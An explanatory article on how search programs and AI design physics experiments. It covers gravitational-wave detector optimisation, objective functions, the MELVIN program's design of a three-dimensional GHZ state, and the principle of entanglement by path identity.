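# Human objectives and the interpretation of unexpected AI-designed physics experiments

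## Who does what when AI designs a physics experiment

Designing a physics experiment means choosing its components (lasers, mirrors, crystals, detectors), how they connect, and the setting of each one. People have traditionally made nearly all of these choices, with computers helping to adjust the settings. Over the past decade, physicists have also written programs that propose the whole arrangement. Some use neural networks or language models, and many are search algorithms coupled to a simulation of known physics. The field calls all of them AI. Several of their designs outperform the best human ones, at least in simulation. But the programs usually return a layout and a list of numbers with no explanation of why the design works, so physicists have to work that out themselves.

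*Nature* published a review of the field, "Designing physics experiments with artificial intelligence", on 2 September 2026. Its fourteen authors include Mario Krenn and Jonathan Klimesch of the University of Tübingen, Lukas Heinrich of the Technical University of Munich, and Philipp Haslinger, who works on quantum technology and electron microscopy. The account of the review below is based on the University of Vienna's 3 September release, *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments*, and on press reports, not on the review itself.

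According to the release, AI can propose experiments in various areas of physics that give more precise results than human designs. Adrien (2026), in *L’IA conçoit désormais des expériences de physique inattendues*, lists quantum optics, particle detectors, antennas for neutrinos (particles that hardly interact with matter) and detectors for gravitational waves (ripples in spacetime). In several of the studies, the designs match or beat those of specialists, and laboratories have built some of these designs. KopalniaWiedzy.pl's *Sztuczna inteligencja pomoże projektować eksperymenty naukowe?* adds other areas that the authors consider promising, such as quantum entanglement in electron microscopy, which is Haslinger's own subject, and better fusion reactors.

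The two press reports differ slightly on the division of labour. Adrien writes that people choose the scientific question, set the material limits and decide how to measure the quality of a solution, and afterwards have to work out why it succeeds. KopalniaWiedzy.pl also leaves the questions, goals and interpretation to people, but links this to an ambition for something close to a universal physics simulator, to which physicists could delegate the arrangement of apparatus as they now delegate tedious calculation. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, a 2026 essay by Krenn and the philosopher Heather Champion, describes a similar division for a future with autonomous machine scientists. People would set the grand directions and would need ways to verify and interpret what the machines propose. Krenn is also an author of the review, so the essay is not independent support for it.

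### The design loop

How cleanly the work divides between humans and AI in practice depends on the steps between the goal and the answer. The search for new gravitational-wave detectors illustrates these steps well. Existing detectors such as LIGO in the United States send laser light up and down two perpendicular arms, each several kilometres long. A passing wave stretches one arm and squeezes the other by a tiny amount, which changes how the light returning from the two arms interferes.

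Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, began with a list of parts: lasers, mirrors, beam splitters (partly reflecting mirrors that divide a beam in two), one-way devices for light, and sources of "squeezed" light with reduced quantum noise. They also required that no light path exceed 4 kilometres, that every suspended mirror weigh between 10 grams and 200 kilograms, and that every component lose at least five millionths of the light. They based these limits on the plans for Voyager, a proposed successor to the present LIGO detectors, to keep the designs within reach of near-future engineering.

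The parts and limits together define the design space, meaning all the layouts that the permitted components and connections allow. It grows very fast. Krenn and colleagues estimated its size for one laser, *n* beam splitters and *m* mirrors. Each beam splitter can face two ways, the beam splitters can occupy 1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2*n* − 1) different sets of positions, and the mirrors then spread over the 3*n* + 1 stretches of beam that result. This gives

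$$2^n \,(2n-1)!!\,\binom{3n+m}{m}$$

layouts, where the double exclamation mark stands for the product of odd numbers. Summed over every mix of beam splitters and mirrors, three elements allow 225 layouts, five allow 59,759 and eight allow more than a billion. The estimate omits layouts in which light travels round a ring, so the true number is higher, though many of the layouts would perform identically or not work as detectors at all. And each layout still has its own reflectivities, lengths and laser powers to set.

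Nobody can build a billion detectors to test them, so the search needs a simulator, a program that predicts from known physics what a candidate design would do. The standard simulator for interferometers is Finesse. *Frequency domain interferometer simulation with higher-order spatial modes* (Freise, Heinzel and colleagues, 2004) describes how Finesse turns the user's description of the apparatus into a set of linear equations and solves them for the light at every point. The simulator limits what a search can discover, because an effect missing from its equations can't change a design's predicted performance. *esQueranto* (Armezzani, Jaouni and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a new simulator for quantum optics, argues that the breadth of the exploration depends as much on the physical model as on the search algorithm.

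Speed matters too, since a search may call the simulator millions of times. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to imitate Finesse, ran the search on this faster network, and sent the results back to Finesse for checking and further training. On their largest test case, they reached a set level of sensitivity in under three and a half hours, compared with more than 32 using Finesse alone. The check is essential because the network is only an approximation, and a search can settle on a design that looks good only because of an error in the network.

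### The goal as a formula

A simulator predicts behaviour. To rank designs the computer also needs an objective function, the formula that turns a candidate design into a score and so states the human goal in a form a computer can optimise. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues used

$$\text{score} = \frac{\log S(f_1) + \log S(f_2) + \dots + \log S(f_{101})}{101} + \text{penalties}$$

and searched for the lowest value. *S*(*f*) is the strain sensitivity at frequency *f*, roughly the smallest relative stretching of space that the detector can register there, so a smaller number means a better detector. The sum runs over 101 frequencies between 1 hertz and 10,000 hertz. The penalties raise the score steeply when the light on any component exceeds what it can bear, for instance 10 milliwatts at the photodetector.

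Each part of this formula contains a decision. Because it averages logarithms, a twofold gain at 30 hertz counts as much as a twofold gain at 3,000 hertz, whatever astronomers hope to observe at either. A small invented example shows how much can hang on such a choice. Suppose a simulator gives these sensitivities, in arbitrary units, for two detectors that do not exist:

| Frequency | Design A | Design B |
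|---|---|---|
| 50 Hz | 16 | 4 |
| 100 Hz | 8 | 2 |
| 200 Hz | 1 | 2 |
| 400 Hz | 8 | 2 |
| 800 Hz | 16 | 4 |
| Average over the band (geometric mean) | 7.0 | 2.6 |

If the goal is the best sensitivity at 200 hertz, A is better by a factor of two, which suits a physicist looking for a spinning neutron star with a steady signal at that frequency. If the goal is the best average sensitivity over the band, B is better by a factor of about 2.6, which suits a physicist looking for pairs of black holes, whose signal rises in frequency as they merge. A search under the first goal would discard B, and the physicists might never learn that it existed.

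An invented Design C, with a sensitivity of 1 at each of the five listed frequencies and 100 everywhere between them, would have the best band average in the table but be nearly useless as a general detector. Krenn and colleagues report the same failure in a real search. When they scored designs at too few frequencies, the program returned detectors with very narrow resonances exactly at the scored frequencies, so they scored 100 frequencies per band instead. Both times, the search correctly optimized the formula it was given, but the first formula did not express what the researchers wanted, which they discovered by looking at the resulting designs.

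Choosing a single score also means deciding how to weigh conflicting goals. This is much harder for particle detectors, where improving one of cost, precision or several kinds of measurement can come at the expense of the others.

### Search and reading

Once the program can score designs, it can start improving them. Many searches use gradient descent. They compute how the score would change if each setting moved slightly, shift all the settings in the direction that improves the score, and repeat. A differentiable simulator provides these slopes directly, but Finesse does not, so Krenn and colleagues had to use numerical methods that required more computation. Gradient descent also tends to get stuck at designs that no small change can improve. Their program therefore kept a pool of thousands of candidates, ran about a thousand optimisations in parallel, picked better candidates more often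 than worse ones, and added a little random noise. The whole search took roughly 1.5 million processor-hours.

AI-generated designs are usually cluttered. In the same project, the program tried setting each mirror to its most or least transparent value and kept the new setting if the sensitivity barely changed, which removed most of the lasers. The physicists then simplified the most promising designs further by hand and noticed that some of the simplified detectors would have unacceptable thermal noise, the jitter of the mirror coatings caused by heat. They raised the minimum length of a light path from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised again. A longer path allows a wider beam on the mirrors, which averages out more of the jitter.

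So people act during the process as well as at its start and end, revising the limits and the objective each time a result shows that something was missing. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* described the humans in mid-2025 as still "doing a lot of baby-sitting". AI has since begun to take over some of that work. *GRACE* (Hill and Ryoo, 2026) presents an AI agent for particle physics that identifies an experimental setup from a prompt in ordinary language, sometimes with a research paper attached, and proposes changes to it. The agent tests these changes in quick approximate models before running a full simulation.

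The last step is interpretation, which means working out why a design succeeds, well enough to say what it depends on. Interpretation goes further than checking that the design works, which anyone can do by running it through a separate simulator. According to Krenn and Champion, understanding the physics behind a computer-designed experiment usually takes weeks. They hope to generalise from that understanding, using the idea behind one design to build others without a new search. Whether physicists need this understanding before they build and use a design is disputed.

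### Tuning settings and searching layouts

Computers have long helped physicists with parameter tuning, in which the layout stays fixed and only its settings vary. HotHardware's *AI Is Inventing Physics Experiments Humans Never Even Imagined* describes a current example from outside the *Nature* review. At Fermilab, near Chicago, AI adjusts the controls of Mu2e, an experiment that looks for muons turning into electrons, but is not asked to redesign it. Layout search also covers which components to use and how to connect them. In the *Nature* review, Adrien presents this wider task as the novelty.

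Choosing a layout and tuning its settings are hard to separate in a computation. Connections are discrete (a mirror is there or it is not), but a gradient needs quantities that vary smoothly. Krenn and colleagues therefore use a template they call a quasi-universal interferometer, a grid of beam splitters with mirrors on every side of each one. A mirror that transmits all light has the same effect as no mirror, so the program can produce very different layouts, including Voyager's, just by tuning transmissions. The template has many parameters, up to 187 for a grid of three by three beam splitters. *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026) instead combines gradient methods for the continuous settings with reinforcement learning for discrete choices such as materials. Reinforcement learning learns from rewards and needs no gradient of the simulator.

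The distinction matters most when someone claims that a machine has beaten a human design. A new layout with optimised settings will look good next to an old one whose settings nobody has optimised for the same goal. For a fair comparison, Krenn and colleagues gave the Voyager layout more than 50 free settings and tuned it separately for each frequency range. In the range from 10 to 30 hertz, their best new design was up to 9.5 times as sensitive as the original Voyager but only up to 2.2 times as sensitive as the tuned one. Much of the apparent advantage could therefore be gained by tuning the old layout, and only the rest needs a new idea to explain it.

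### Quantum optics in brief

The field's early successes came from quantum optics, beginning with MELVIN, a program Krenn wrote as a student in Vienna when his group could not find a layout for an experiment by hand. Quantum optics experiments have simpler components than a gravitational-wave detector, but their goals need some explanation.

Experiments of this kind work with single photons, the particles of light. A photon can carry a value, for example 0 if its polarisation is horizontal and 1 if it is vertical, and it can also be in a superposition of both. The usual source is a crystal pumped by a laser, in which a pump photon occasionally converts into a pair of photons with lower energy. Nobody can order a pair on demand. In the standard description, which Armezzani and colleagues build into their simulator, a pump pulse yields exactly *k* pairs with probability

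$$P(k) = \frac{\tanh^{2k} r}{\cosh^2 r},$$

where *r* measures how strongly the laser drives the crystal. At *r* = 0.1 the crystal emits one pair in about 1 per cent of pulses and two pairs in about 0.01 per cent. Driving it harder gives more pairs but also a larger share of unwanted double ones.

When two identical photons enter a balanced beam splitter from different sides, they always leave by the same exit. They could leave by different exits only if both passed through or both bounced off. Quantum mechanics assigns each of these possibilities an amplitude, a number that can be negative, and here the two amplitudes cancel. If anything distinguishes the photons, such as their colour or arrival time, the cancellation fails and they leave separately half the time. Much of the work of designing quantum-optics experiments is arranging for unwanted outcomes to cancel like this.

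Two photons are entangled when their joint state cannot be split into a state for each. In the state

$$\frac{|00\rangle + |11\rangle}{\sqrt{2}}$$

neither photon has a definite value, yet measurements of the two always agree. A GHZ state, named after Daniel Greenberger, Michael Horne and Anton Zeilinger, extends this to three or more particles, as in (|000⟩ + |111⟩)/√2.

Crystals produce photons in pairs, so making a GHZ state means combining pairs. In one method, two crystals each emit an entangled pair, and one photon from each pair enters a polarising beam splitter, which transmits 0 and reflects 1. If the two photons have the same value, one leaves by each exit. If their values differ, both leave by the same exit. The experimenter puts a detector in each of the four paths and keeps only the runs in which all four fire. Only the terms 0000 and 1111 survive, in superposition, which is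 a four-photon GHZ state. A suitable measurement on one photon leaves the other three in the GHZ state above. Keeping only the runs in which a chosen set of detectors fires is called post-selection. It also removes runs in which one crystal emitted two pairs and the other none. Post-selection discards most runs. If each crystal emits a pair in 1 per cent of pulses, even perfect detectors would keep only about one pulse in 20,000. Detecting the four photons also absorbs them, so the experimenter can confirm the state only by destroying it. An alternative is heralding, in which the detection of some extra photons indicates that the remaining ones, still undetected, are in the wanted state.

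Physicists score such an experiment by its fidelity, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how close the produced state is to the intended one. Counting matching outcomes is not enough. A source that emits 000 half the time and 111 half the time, with no superposition, gives the same counts as a GHZ state when each photon is measured as 0 or 1, but its fidelity with the GHZ state is only one half.

These pieces fit into the same loop as the detectors. In one of their demonstrations, Armezzani and colleagues wanted eight photons in a superposition of "all in the first path" and "all in the second". They sent ten photons into a fixed mesh of six beam splitters and four phase shifters, and accepted a run when two detectors in the remaining paths registered one photon each. The program minimised

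$$\mathcal{L} = (1-F) + \lambda\,(1-p_h),$$

where *F* is the fidelity and *p*<sub>h</sub> the probability that the two detectors give the accepted signal. It adjusted the mesh in 4,000 steps, which took 18.8 seconds on one graphics processor. Someone still had to choose λ, the weight on success probability. With λ at zero, a flawless state that turns up once in a billion runs scores exactly as well as one that turns up in every other run.

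## MELVIN and the three-dimensional GHZ state

In late 2013, physicists in Anton Zeilinger's group at the University of Vienna were trying to make a GHZ state that nobody had produced before. In the GHZ states described above, each photon has two possible values. The group wanted three photons with three values each, in the state

$$\frac{|000\rangle + |111\rangle + |222\rangle}{\sqrt{3}}.$$

Polarisation offers only two values, so the researchers turned to orbital angular momentum. Light can have a wavefront that twists around the beam like a corkscrew, and the number of twists, ℓ, can be any whole number, negative if the twist runs the other way. A suitable crystal emits pairs of photons with opposite twists, in a superposition of (0, 0), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The researchers then had to work out how to combine two such pairs.

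According to Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived*, three experimentalists and a theorist spent weeks drawing layouts on blackboards and calculating what they would produce, but none worked. Erhard, Malik and colleagues (2017) recall in *Experimental GHZ Entanglement beyond Qubits* that they had tried to exploit the symmetries of the state and analogies with the two-value experiments. Krenn eventually decided that he was only guessing, and that a computer could guess much faster. He wrote a program to calculate a layout's output, then extended it to assemble the layouts as well. APS Physics' *Computer Chooses Quantum Experiments* reports that he let it run overnight and found a file called "solution.txt" in the morning.

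### How the program searches

*Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Malik and colleagues, 2016) describes the program, called MELVIN. Each attempt starts with two crystals and six paths, four for the photons and two empty ones to allow more variety. MELVIN places parts from a toolbox in these paths at random. For the GHZ problem, the toolbox held beam splitters, mirrors, holograms that add a fixed number of twists, Dove prisms (which flip and rotate the light's wavefront), and parity sorters, which separate photons with an even number of twists from those with an odd number.

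The program then calculates the resulting state with exact algebra. Every part is a substitution rule. A hologram in path *a* replaces *a*[ℓ] with *a*[ℓ + *n*]. A beam splitter between paths *a* and *b* makes the replacements

$$a[\ell] \to \frac{b[\ell] + i\,a[-\ell]}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b[\ell] \to \frac{a[\ell] + i\,b[-\ell]}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

So a photon either crosses into the other path unchanged or reflects with its twist reversed, as a mirror reverses a corkscrew. Because of this, the interference described in the previous section now happens between photons with opposite twists. If one arrives with ℓ = 3 and the other with ℓ = −3, they always leave along the same path.

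After the last part, MELVIN keeps only the terms with one photon in each of the four detected paths. It uses one photon as a trigger, so that a particular detection of that photon signals the wanted state in the other three. It then checks that state against criteria set by the user. This objective function is a pass-or-fail test, so it doesn't show how to improve a layout that fails. MELVIN discards the failed layout and starts again.

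The program then simplifies any layout that passes. It removes parts to see whether the result changes, replaces complicated parts with plain mirrors where that makes no difference, and rearranges paths to eliminate unused ones. Sometimes it has to remove several parts at once. For example, four beam splitters in a row can form two interferometers that together do nothing, but removing only one beam splitter would spoil the output.

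This search is cruder than gradient descent, but its output is easier to read. Krenn, Erhard and Zeilinger point out in *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (2020) that a layout of discrete parts usually gives a state with only a few terms, whose probabilities are simple fractions. A person can follow such a state through the apparatus by hand.

### Asking for more than the GHZ state

There were about 10<sup>15</sup> possible configurations. The main run took about 150 hours on a laptop, and testing every configuration in that time would have required checking nearly two billion a second. A random search like this can only succeed if acceptable answers are fairly common, so the wording of the goal matters a great deal.

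Krenn and his co-authors did not ask for the GHZ state alone. They used a broader description of entanglement called the Schmidt-rank vector, which the mathematical physicists Marcus Huber and Julio de Vicente had introduced. For three photons it consists of three numbers, usually written from largest to smallest. Each number says in how many dimensions one photon is entangled with the other two. To find it, one writes the whole state as a sum of products, each combining a state of that photon with a state of the other two, so that the states on each side are perfectly distinguishable from one another. The number of products is the photon's entry in the vector. (Formally, it is the rank of the photon's reduced density matrix, which describes everything that measurements on that photon alone can reveal.)

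The three-value GHZ state has the vector (3,3,3). Now consider

$$\frac{|000\rangle + |111\rangle + |221\rangle}{\sqrt{3}}.$$

The first two photons still need three products each. The last photon needs only two, because its value 0 goes with |00⟩ and its value 1 goes with |11⟩ + |22⟩. The vector is therefore (3,3,2). An entry of 1 would mean that a photon is not entangled with the others. Some vectors, such as (5,2,2), are impossible, because two photons with two levels each have only four joint levels, which limits the remaining photon's entry to at most 4.

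MELVIN accepted any maximally entangled state with no 1 in its vector. The run produced 51 designs for states entangled in different ways, and one of them was for the (3,3,3) state the group had been looking for. MELVIN first found that design in only about five hours on one processor core, according to the 2020 review.

Even a search for GHZ states alone benefits from a loose definition. The entanglement does not depend on which three twist values a photon uses, or on which of them is labelled 0, 1 and 2. Krenn and colleagues assumed in their review that each photon could use values from −2 to 2. That gives 60 ordered choices of three values per photon and 60<sup>3</sup> = 216,000 for all three photons, or 36,000 once choices that merely reorder the terms count as one. The two relative phases between the terms, with eight allowed settings each, multiply this by 64, giving about 2.3 million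 acceptable states instead of one. If the terms may also have unequal weights, which an experimenter can correct with filters, there are more than 50 million. The search does not speed up by the same factor, because real components cannot reach all of these states.

The group later went further when searching for a quantum gate, an operation in which one photon controls what happens to another. After many attempts with different objective functions, they settled on criteria that some unsuitable layouts would also pass, because they had learned from earlier searches that a person can often repair a layout that almost works.

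### Nine terms, then five, then three

The GHZ design has four parts: a parity sorter, a mirror, a hologram and a beam splitter. One crystal sends photons into paths A and B, and the other into C and D. Each pair has three possible combinations of twists, so together there are nine possibilities. A three-value GHZ state contains only the three in which both crystals emitted the same combination, so the design has to eliminate the other six.

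The photons in paths B and C enter the parity sorter, which treats even and odd photons the way the polarising beam splitter in the previous section treats 0 and 1. If one photon is even and the other odd, both leave by the same exit and post-selection removes the run. This eliminates the four possibilities in which only one crystal emitted (0, 0).

Five are left, and two are still mismatched. If the experimenter stopped here and used the photon in A as the trigger, the result would be a (3,3,2) state. The photon in B always has the opposite twist to the one in A, so a two-value trigger would leave the photon in B with only two values. The design mixes A with C to break this link.

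The mirror reverses the twist of the photon in A, and the hologram then subtracts 2 from the twist. Next, A and C meet at the beam splitter. Finally, the detector in A accepts only a photon in the superposition |0⟩ + |1⟩. The table follows the five remaining possibilities through these steps, using the term-by-term calculation from Krenn and colleagues' supplement.

| Twists in A, B, C, D after the sorter | A and C at the beam splitter | A afterwards | B, C, D after the trigger |
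|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | −2, 0 | 0 or 2 | 0, −2, 0 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | −3, 1 | 1 or 3 | −1, −3, −1 |
| −1, 1, −1, 1 | −1, −1 | −1 or 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, −1, −1, 1 | −3, −1 | −1 or 3 | nothing |
| −1, 1, 1, −1 | −1, 1 | no separate photons | nothing |

The mismatched possibilities are in the last two rows, and they disappear for different reasons. In one, the photon in A ends up with −1 or 3 twists, which the trigger never accepts. In the other, the photons meet with opposite twists and leave the beam splitter together, so one detector stays silent. The trigger can't tell 0 from 1, so its click does not reveal which of the remaining possibilities occurred, and the three stay in superposition. The photons in B, C and D are then in the state

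$$\frac{|0,-2,0\rangle + |-1,-3,-1\rangle - |1,1,1\rangle}{\sqrt{3}},$$

where each photon has three different values. Relabelling them gives |000⟩ + |111⟩ + |222⟩, and a phase adjustment on one photon takes care of the minus sign.

The hologram is essential because, without it, interference at the beam splitter would remove three of the five possibilities, including ones the state needs. The design would work without the mirror if the crystals emitted only photons with twists of −1, 0 and 1, but real crystals also emit photons with more twists. Without the mirror, those photons would reduce the result to an ordinary two-value GHZ state.

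Krenn could do this calculation in 2016, but he did not feel he understood it. In Physics World's *Computer program dreams up new quantum experiments*, he said one intricate step was "very difficult to explain intuitively", although he could write it all down mathematically. He did not name the step there, but it was probably the meeting of A and C, which the MELVIN paper also calls intricate.

The explanation in terms of matched and mismatched emissions comes from Erhard and colleagues, who treat the four parts as one device with three inputs and three outputs and draw the nine possibilities as lines connecting the two crystals. Their paper is dated August 2017, a year and a half after the MELVIN paper came out, but they were also building the experiment, so the gap doesn't show how long they took to understand the design. According to Scientific American, it usually took days or weeks to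 understand a MELVIN design, but almost no time to understand one from its much faster successor, Theseus.

The explanation also did not provide a recipe for GHZ states with more dimensions. Physicists know how to add particles to an ordinary GHZ state, but Erhard and colleagues wrote that no such recipe existed for adding dimensions. MELVIN's published list has no design for (4,4,4), the vector of a four-dimensional GHZ state.

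### Tricks and leftovers of the toolbox

The group did learn some techniques that apply to more than one design. In 50 of the 51 designs, one of the four paths runs from its crystal to its detector without mixing with the others. This allows post-selection to remove the runs in which one crystal emitted two pairs and the other none.

Suppose that path D stays unmixed and the crystals emit four photons in total. If the crystal feeding D emits nothing, D's detector does not fire. If it emits two pairs, two photons go into D and only two are left for the other three detectors. All four detectors can therefore fire only if each crystal emits exactly one pair.

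The unmixed path also makes the layout asymmetric, even though the GHZ state is symmetric across its three photons. In the University of Vienna's *Quantum experiments designed by machines* (2016), Zeilinger said that people naturally look for setups with the symmetry of the state they want, and would probably never have found this one. The group's own failed attempts had relied on symmetry.

The designs use another trick to make states with more than six dimensions from two pairs with three values each. They use a hologram to shift the twists from one crystal before combining them with those from the other. A shift of 5, for instance, turns −1, 0 and 1 into 4, 5 and 6, so the two sets of values no longer overlap and there are more values to entangle.

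Other oddities reflect MELVIN's toolbox more than the physics. Some designs needed to weaken one beam so that all the terms would have equal weight. An experimenter would use a neutral-density filter, a piece of darkened glass, but the toolbox had none, so MELVIN used beam splitters, discarding half the light into another path. There is no deeper reason for those beam splitters, but only someone who knows what was in the toolbox would see this.

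Including a parity sorter in the toolbox as a finished part also cut MELVIN's search time by a factor of about 25. A parity sorter is an interferometer made of beam splitters, mirrors and Dove prisms, so MELVIN could in principle have assembled one from simpler parts. *Multi-photon entanglement in high dimensions* (Malik, Erhard and colleagues, 2015) explains that the light in one arm rotates by 180 degrees relative to the other, which changes the sign of the wave if the number of twists is odd and leaves it alone if the number is even. Photons with odd and even numbers of twists therefore interfere differently and leave by different exits. Physicists had published this device in 2002, and it became the first step of the GHZ design.

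### Adding its own parts

MELVIN can also add to the toolbox itself, by storing a successful layout as a single new part. Krenn and his co-authors tested this on a different task. They wanted cyclic rotations, operations that move a photon through a series of states and back to the start, such as

$$|-1\rangle \to |0\rangle \to |1\rangle \to |2\rangle \to |-1\rangle,$$

where the numbers are twists. Other cycles also used the photon's polarisation and path. With three paths and a slightly different toolbox there were about 10<sup>22</sup> configurations. Again the goal was broad. MELVIN calculated what a layout did to a large set of input states and looked for the longest closed cycle, whichever states it contained.

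The authors ran the search for 250 hours without learning, then ten times with learning, starting each time from the original toolbox.

| Cycle length | Found in 250 hours without learning | Average time with learning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | never | within 90 minutes |
| 4 | 3 times | within 3.5 hours |
| 6 | 4 times | within 90 minutes |
| 8 | never | within 3.5 hours |

Each of the ten learning runs found all four cycles within eight hours. Three or four finds are too few for an exact comparison, but the paper's estimate of a more than tenfold speed-up looks safe.

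The eight-step cycle reuses the whole four-step cycle, placing it between two polarising beam splitters and adding a plate afterwards that switches the polarisation. Horizontally polarised photons go through the four-step cycle and advance by one twist value, while vertically polarised ones bypass it. Since the plate switches the polarisation each time, a photon advances on every other pass and needs eight passes to return to its starting state. A person who already knows the four-step cycle can understand the larger design fairly easily.

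MELVIN also discards stored parts at random. The authors could have made it keep the most useful ones, but they worried that its solutions would then become increasingly similar. APS Physics quotes Terry Rudolph of Imperial College London, who expected that few designs beyond the simplest combinations of parts would be understandable.

### Building the state

The Vienna group began with the easier (3,3,2) state, which needs only the parity sorter. Malik and colleagues measured a fidelity of 0.801 ± 0.018. A state whose vector is smaller than (3,3,2) can reach a fidelity of at most 2/3, so the result confirmed the entanglement they wanted. Krenn's later group at the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light lists this experiment on its web page among those that MELVIN's solutions led to. Malik and colleagues give the program less credit in their paper. They present the sorter as a counterpart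 of the polarising beam splitter in older experiments and cite the MELVIN work only for more complex states.

MELVIN's design produced the three-value GHZ state. Erhard and colleagues recorded 1,652 four-photon events in 378 hours, about four an hour, spread over 219 different measurements. After subtracting accidental coincidences, they found a fidelity of 75.2 per cent, with an uncertainty of 2.9 percentage points. The maximum fidelity for any state in which at least one photon has fewer than three entangled levels is again 2/3, and the result exceeds it by about three standard deviations.

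Much of the shortfall arose because the photons were not quite identical. Interference at the beam splitter should have eliminated one of the mismatched possibilities, but suppressed it by only 83.4 per cent. MELVIN's calculation had treated the photons as identical in everything but their path and twist. Events in which the crystals emitted three pairs, which the unmixed path does not exclude, mattered much less, as the researchers estimated that there was only about one for every 2,000 four-photon events.

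Physicists wanted the state partly to test local realism, the idea that particles have definite properties before anyone measures them and that no influence travels faster than light. Local realism limits a certain combination of measurement results to 6, while quantum mechanics allows 9. Erhard and colleagues estimated that their state would give 6.26 ± 0.25, only about one standard deviation above the limit. They considered a test realistic but did not carry it out.

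Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Observation of Genuine High-dimensional Multi-partite Non-locality in Entangled Photon States*, later made a three-value GHZ state of three photons with a fidelity of 0.910 ± 0.006. That was high enough for a test of this kind, and the results violated local realism by a wide margin. They encoded the values in the photons' paths and, instead of MELVIN's GHZ layout, used a scheme based on path identity, a principle that Krenn and his colleagues had drawn from another of the program's designs.

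## Entanglement by path identity: a principle drawn from a puzzling design

In early 2016, Krenn was reading printouts of MELVIN's results in a Vienna café when he came to one that made no sense. He told Scientific American that he remembers thinking, "My program has a bug because the solution cannot exist." The program had no bug, and the design used a trick Krenn had never seen. Within months, he and his colleagues had turned it into a general method for entangling photons.

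The group behind this design was searching for three-photon states with many different Schmidt-rank vectors, rather than for a single target state. A Schmidt-rank vector is a list of three numbers that describe in how many dimensions each photon is entangled with the others. Krenn and colleagues report in their 2020 review that roughly 50,000 processor-hours of searching yielded 21 different vectors. One was (10,6,6), and the other 20 had no entry larger than 9.

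Krenn expected a limit of 9 because MELVIN had only two crystals, each emitting pairs with three possible combinations of twists. One pair from each crystal gives 3 × 3 = 9 combinations. But this count leaves out the runs in which one crystal emits two pairs and the other none. Most of MELVIN's designs remove those runs by leaving one path unmixed, as the previous section explained. The odd design kept them, so its four-photon state was a superposition of three cases, in which crystal 1 emitted both pairs, crystal 2 emitted both, or each emitted one. Two pairs from the same crystal can combine their twists in six ways, so the runs with both pairs from one crystal add as many as twelve combinations to the original nine.

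This was hard to see in the layout because MELVIN had put the crystals inside an interferometer instead of at the start of the experiment. Krenn eventually saw that the arrangement was equivalent to one with more than two crystals whose photons share the same paths to the detectors. Krenn and colleagues say on their group's web page that the analysis took "dozens of hours". By October Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues had written up the principle in *Entanglement by Path Identity* (2016).

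### Two crystals in a row

*Experimental High-Dimensional Entanglement by Path Identity* (Kysela, Erhard and colleagues, 2019) describes the simplest version, which needs two crystals, A and B, and produces one pair of photons. A laser pumps both crystals so weakly that they almost never emit more than one pair between them. Photons from A travel through B and then follow the same paths as B's photons. Each crystal emits only untwisted photons, in the state |0,0⟩, which is not entangled. A spiral-shaped plate between the crystals adds one twist to each photon from A. A pair from B therefore reaches the detectors as |0,0⟩ and a pair from A as |1,1⟩.

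Suppose that the photons' colour, direction or arrival time also revealed which crystal had fired. The experimenter would then have an ordinary mixture, half |0,0⟩ and half |1,1⟩. If the twist is the only difference, the two alternatives add as amplitudes:

$$|\psi\rangle = \frac{|0,0\rangle + e^{i\varphi}|1,1\rangle}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The phase φ depends on the distances the light travels, and the experimenter can adjust it. This state is entangled, although neither crystal emitted an entangled pair.

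A measurement can tell the superposition from the mixture. Let the experimenter count how often both photons turn up in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. For the mixture, the answer is a quarter of the time, whatever the phase. For the superposition, the two amplitudes combine before squaring, which gives

$$P = \frac{|1+e^{i\varphi}|^2}{8} = \frac{1+\cos\varphi}{4}.$$

This varies between zero and one half as the phase changes.

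Hiding which crystal a photon pair came from takes precise alignment. In the Vienna group's 2021 review *Quantum Indistinguishability by Path Identity*, Hochrainer, Lahiri and colleagues explain that the distances travelled by the two photons typically have to match to within tens of micrometres. Otherwise, their relative timing could reveal the source crystal.

Each further crystal, with another plate before it, adds a dimension. With *d* crystals the state is

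$$|\psi\rangle = \sum_{\ell=0}^{d-1} c_\ell\,|\ell,\ell\rangle.$$

The pump power at each crystal sets the size of its coefficient, and phase shifters set the phases. A single crystal that directly emits twisted pairs gives the experimenter less control, because it produces pairs with many twists less often than pairs with few twists.

### The experiments of the early 1990s

Physicists had overlapped the paths from two crystals long before MELVIN. In 1991 Xin Yu Zou, Li Jun Wang and Leonard Mandel at the University of Rochester tried an idea of Zhe-Yu Ou's. One crystal emitted into paths *a* and *b*, the other into *c* and *d*, and they aligned *b* with *d*:

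$$\frac{|a\rangle|b\rangle + |c\rangle|d\rangle}{\sqrt{2}} \;\to\; \frac{|a\rangle + |c\rangle}{\sqrt{2}}\,|d\rangle.$$

The photon in *d* no longer reveals which crystal produced the pair, so its partner is in a superposition of *a* and *c*. Those two paths interfere at a beam splitter. A phase shifter in *b*, between the crystals, shifts the interference pattern even though the photons forming the pattern never passed through it. This effect is called induced coherence. Blocking *b* destroys the interference, because a photon in *d* can then only have come from the second crystal.

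In 1994 Thomas Herzog, John Rarity, Harald Weinfurter and Zeilinger overlapped both paths. Because nothing distinguished one crystal's pairs from the other's, the state was proportional to (1 + e<sup>iφ</sup>)|a,b⟩, and the phase φ controlled how many pairs came out. Two crystals that would each emit 1,000 pairs a second can together emit from 0 to 4,000.

Neither experiment used the overlap to make entangled pairs, but Lucien Hardy had already proposed doing so in 1992. In Hardy's scheme the two crystals share both paths, and a change of polarisation between them gives (|HH⟩ + |VV⟩)/√2, where H and V stand for horizontal and vertical polarisation. Experimenters built such a source in 1995, and it is still in common use. The twisted-photon example above uses the same scheme with a different property in place of polarisation. The 2016 paper treats a polarisation source of this type as the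 simplest special case of its method, but its claim that nobody had yet studied Ou's idea as a way of generating entanglement is hard to accept given Hardy's proposal.

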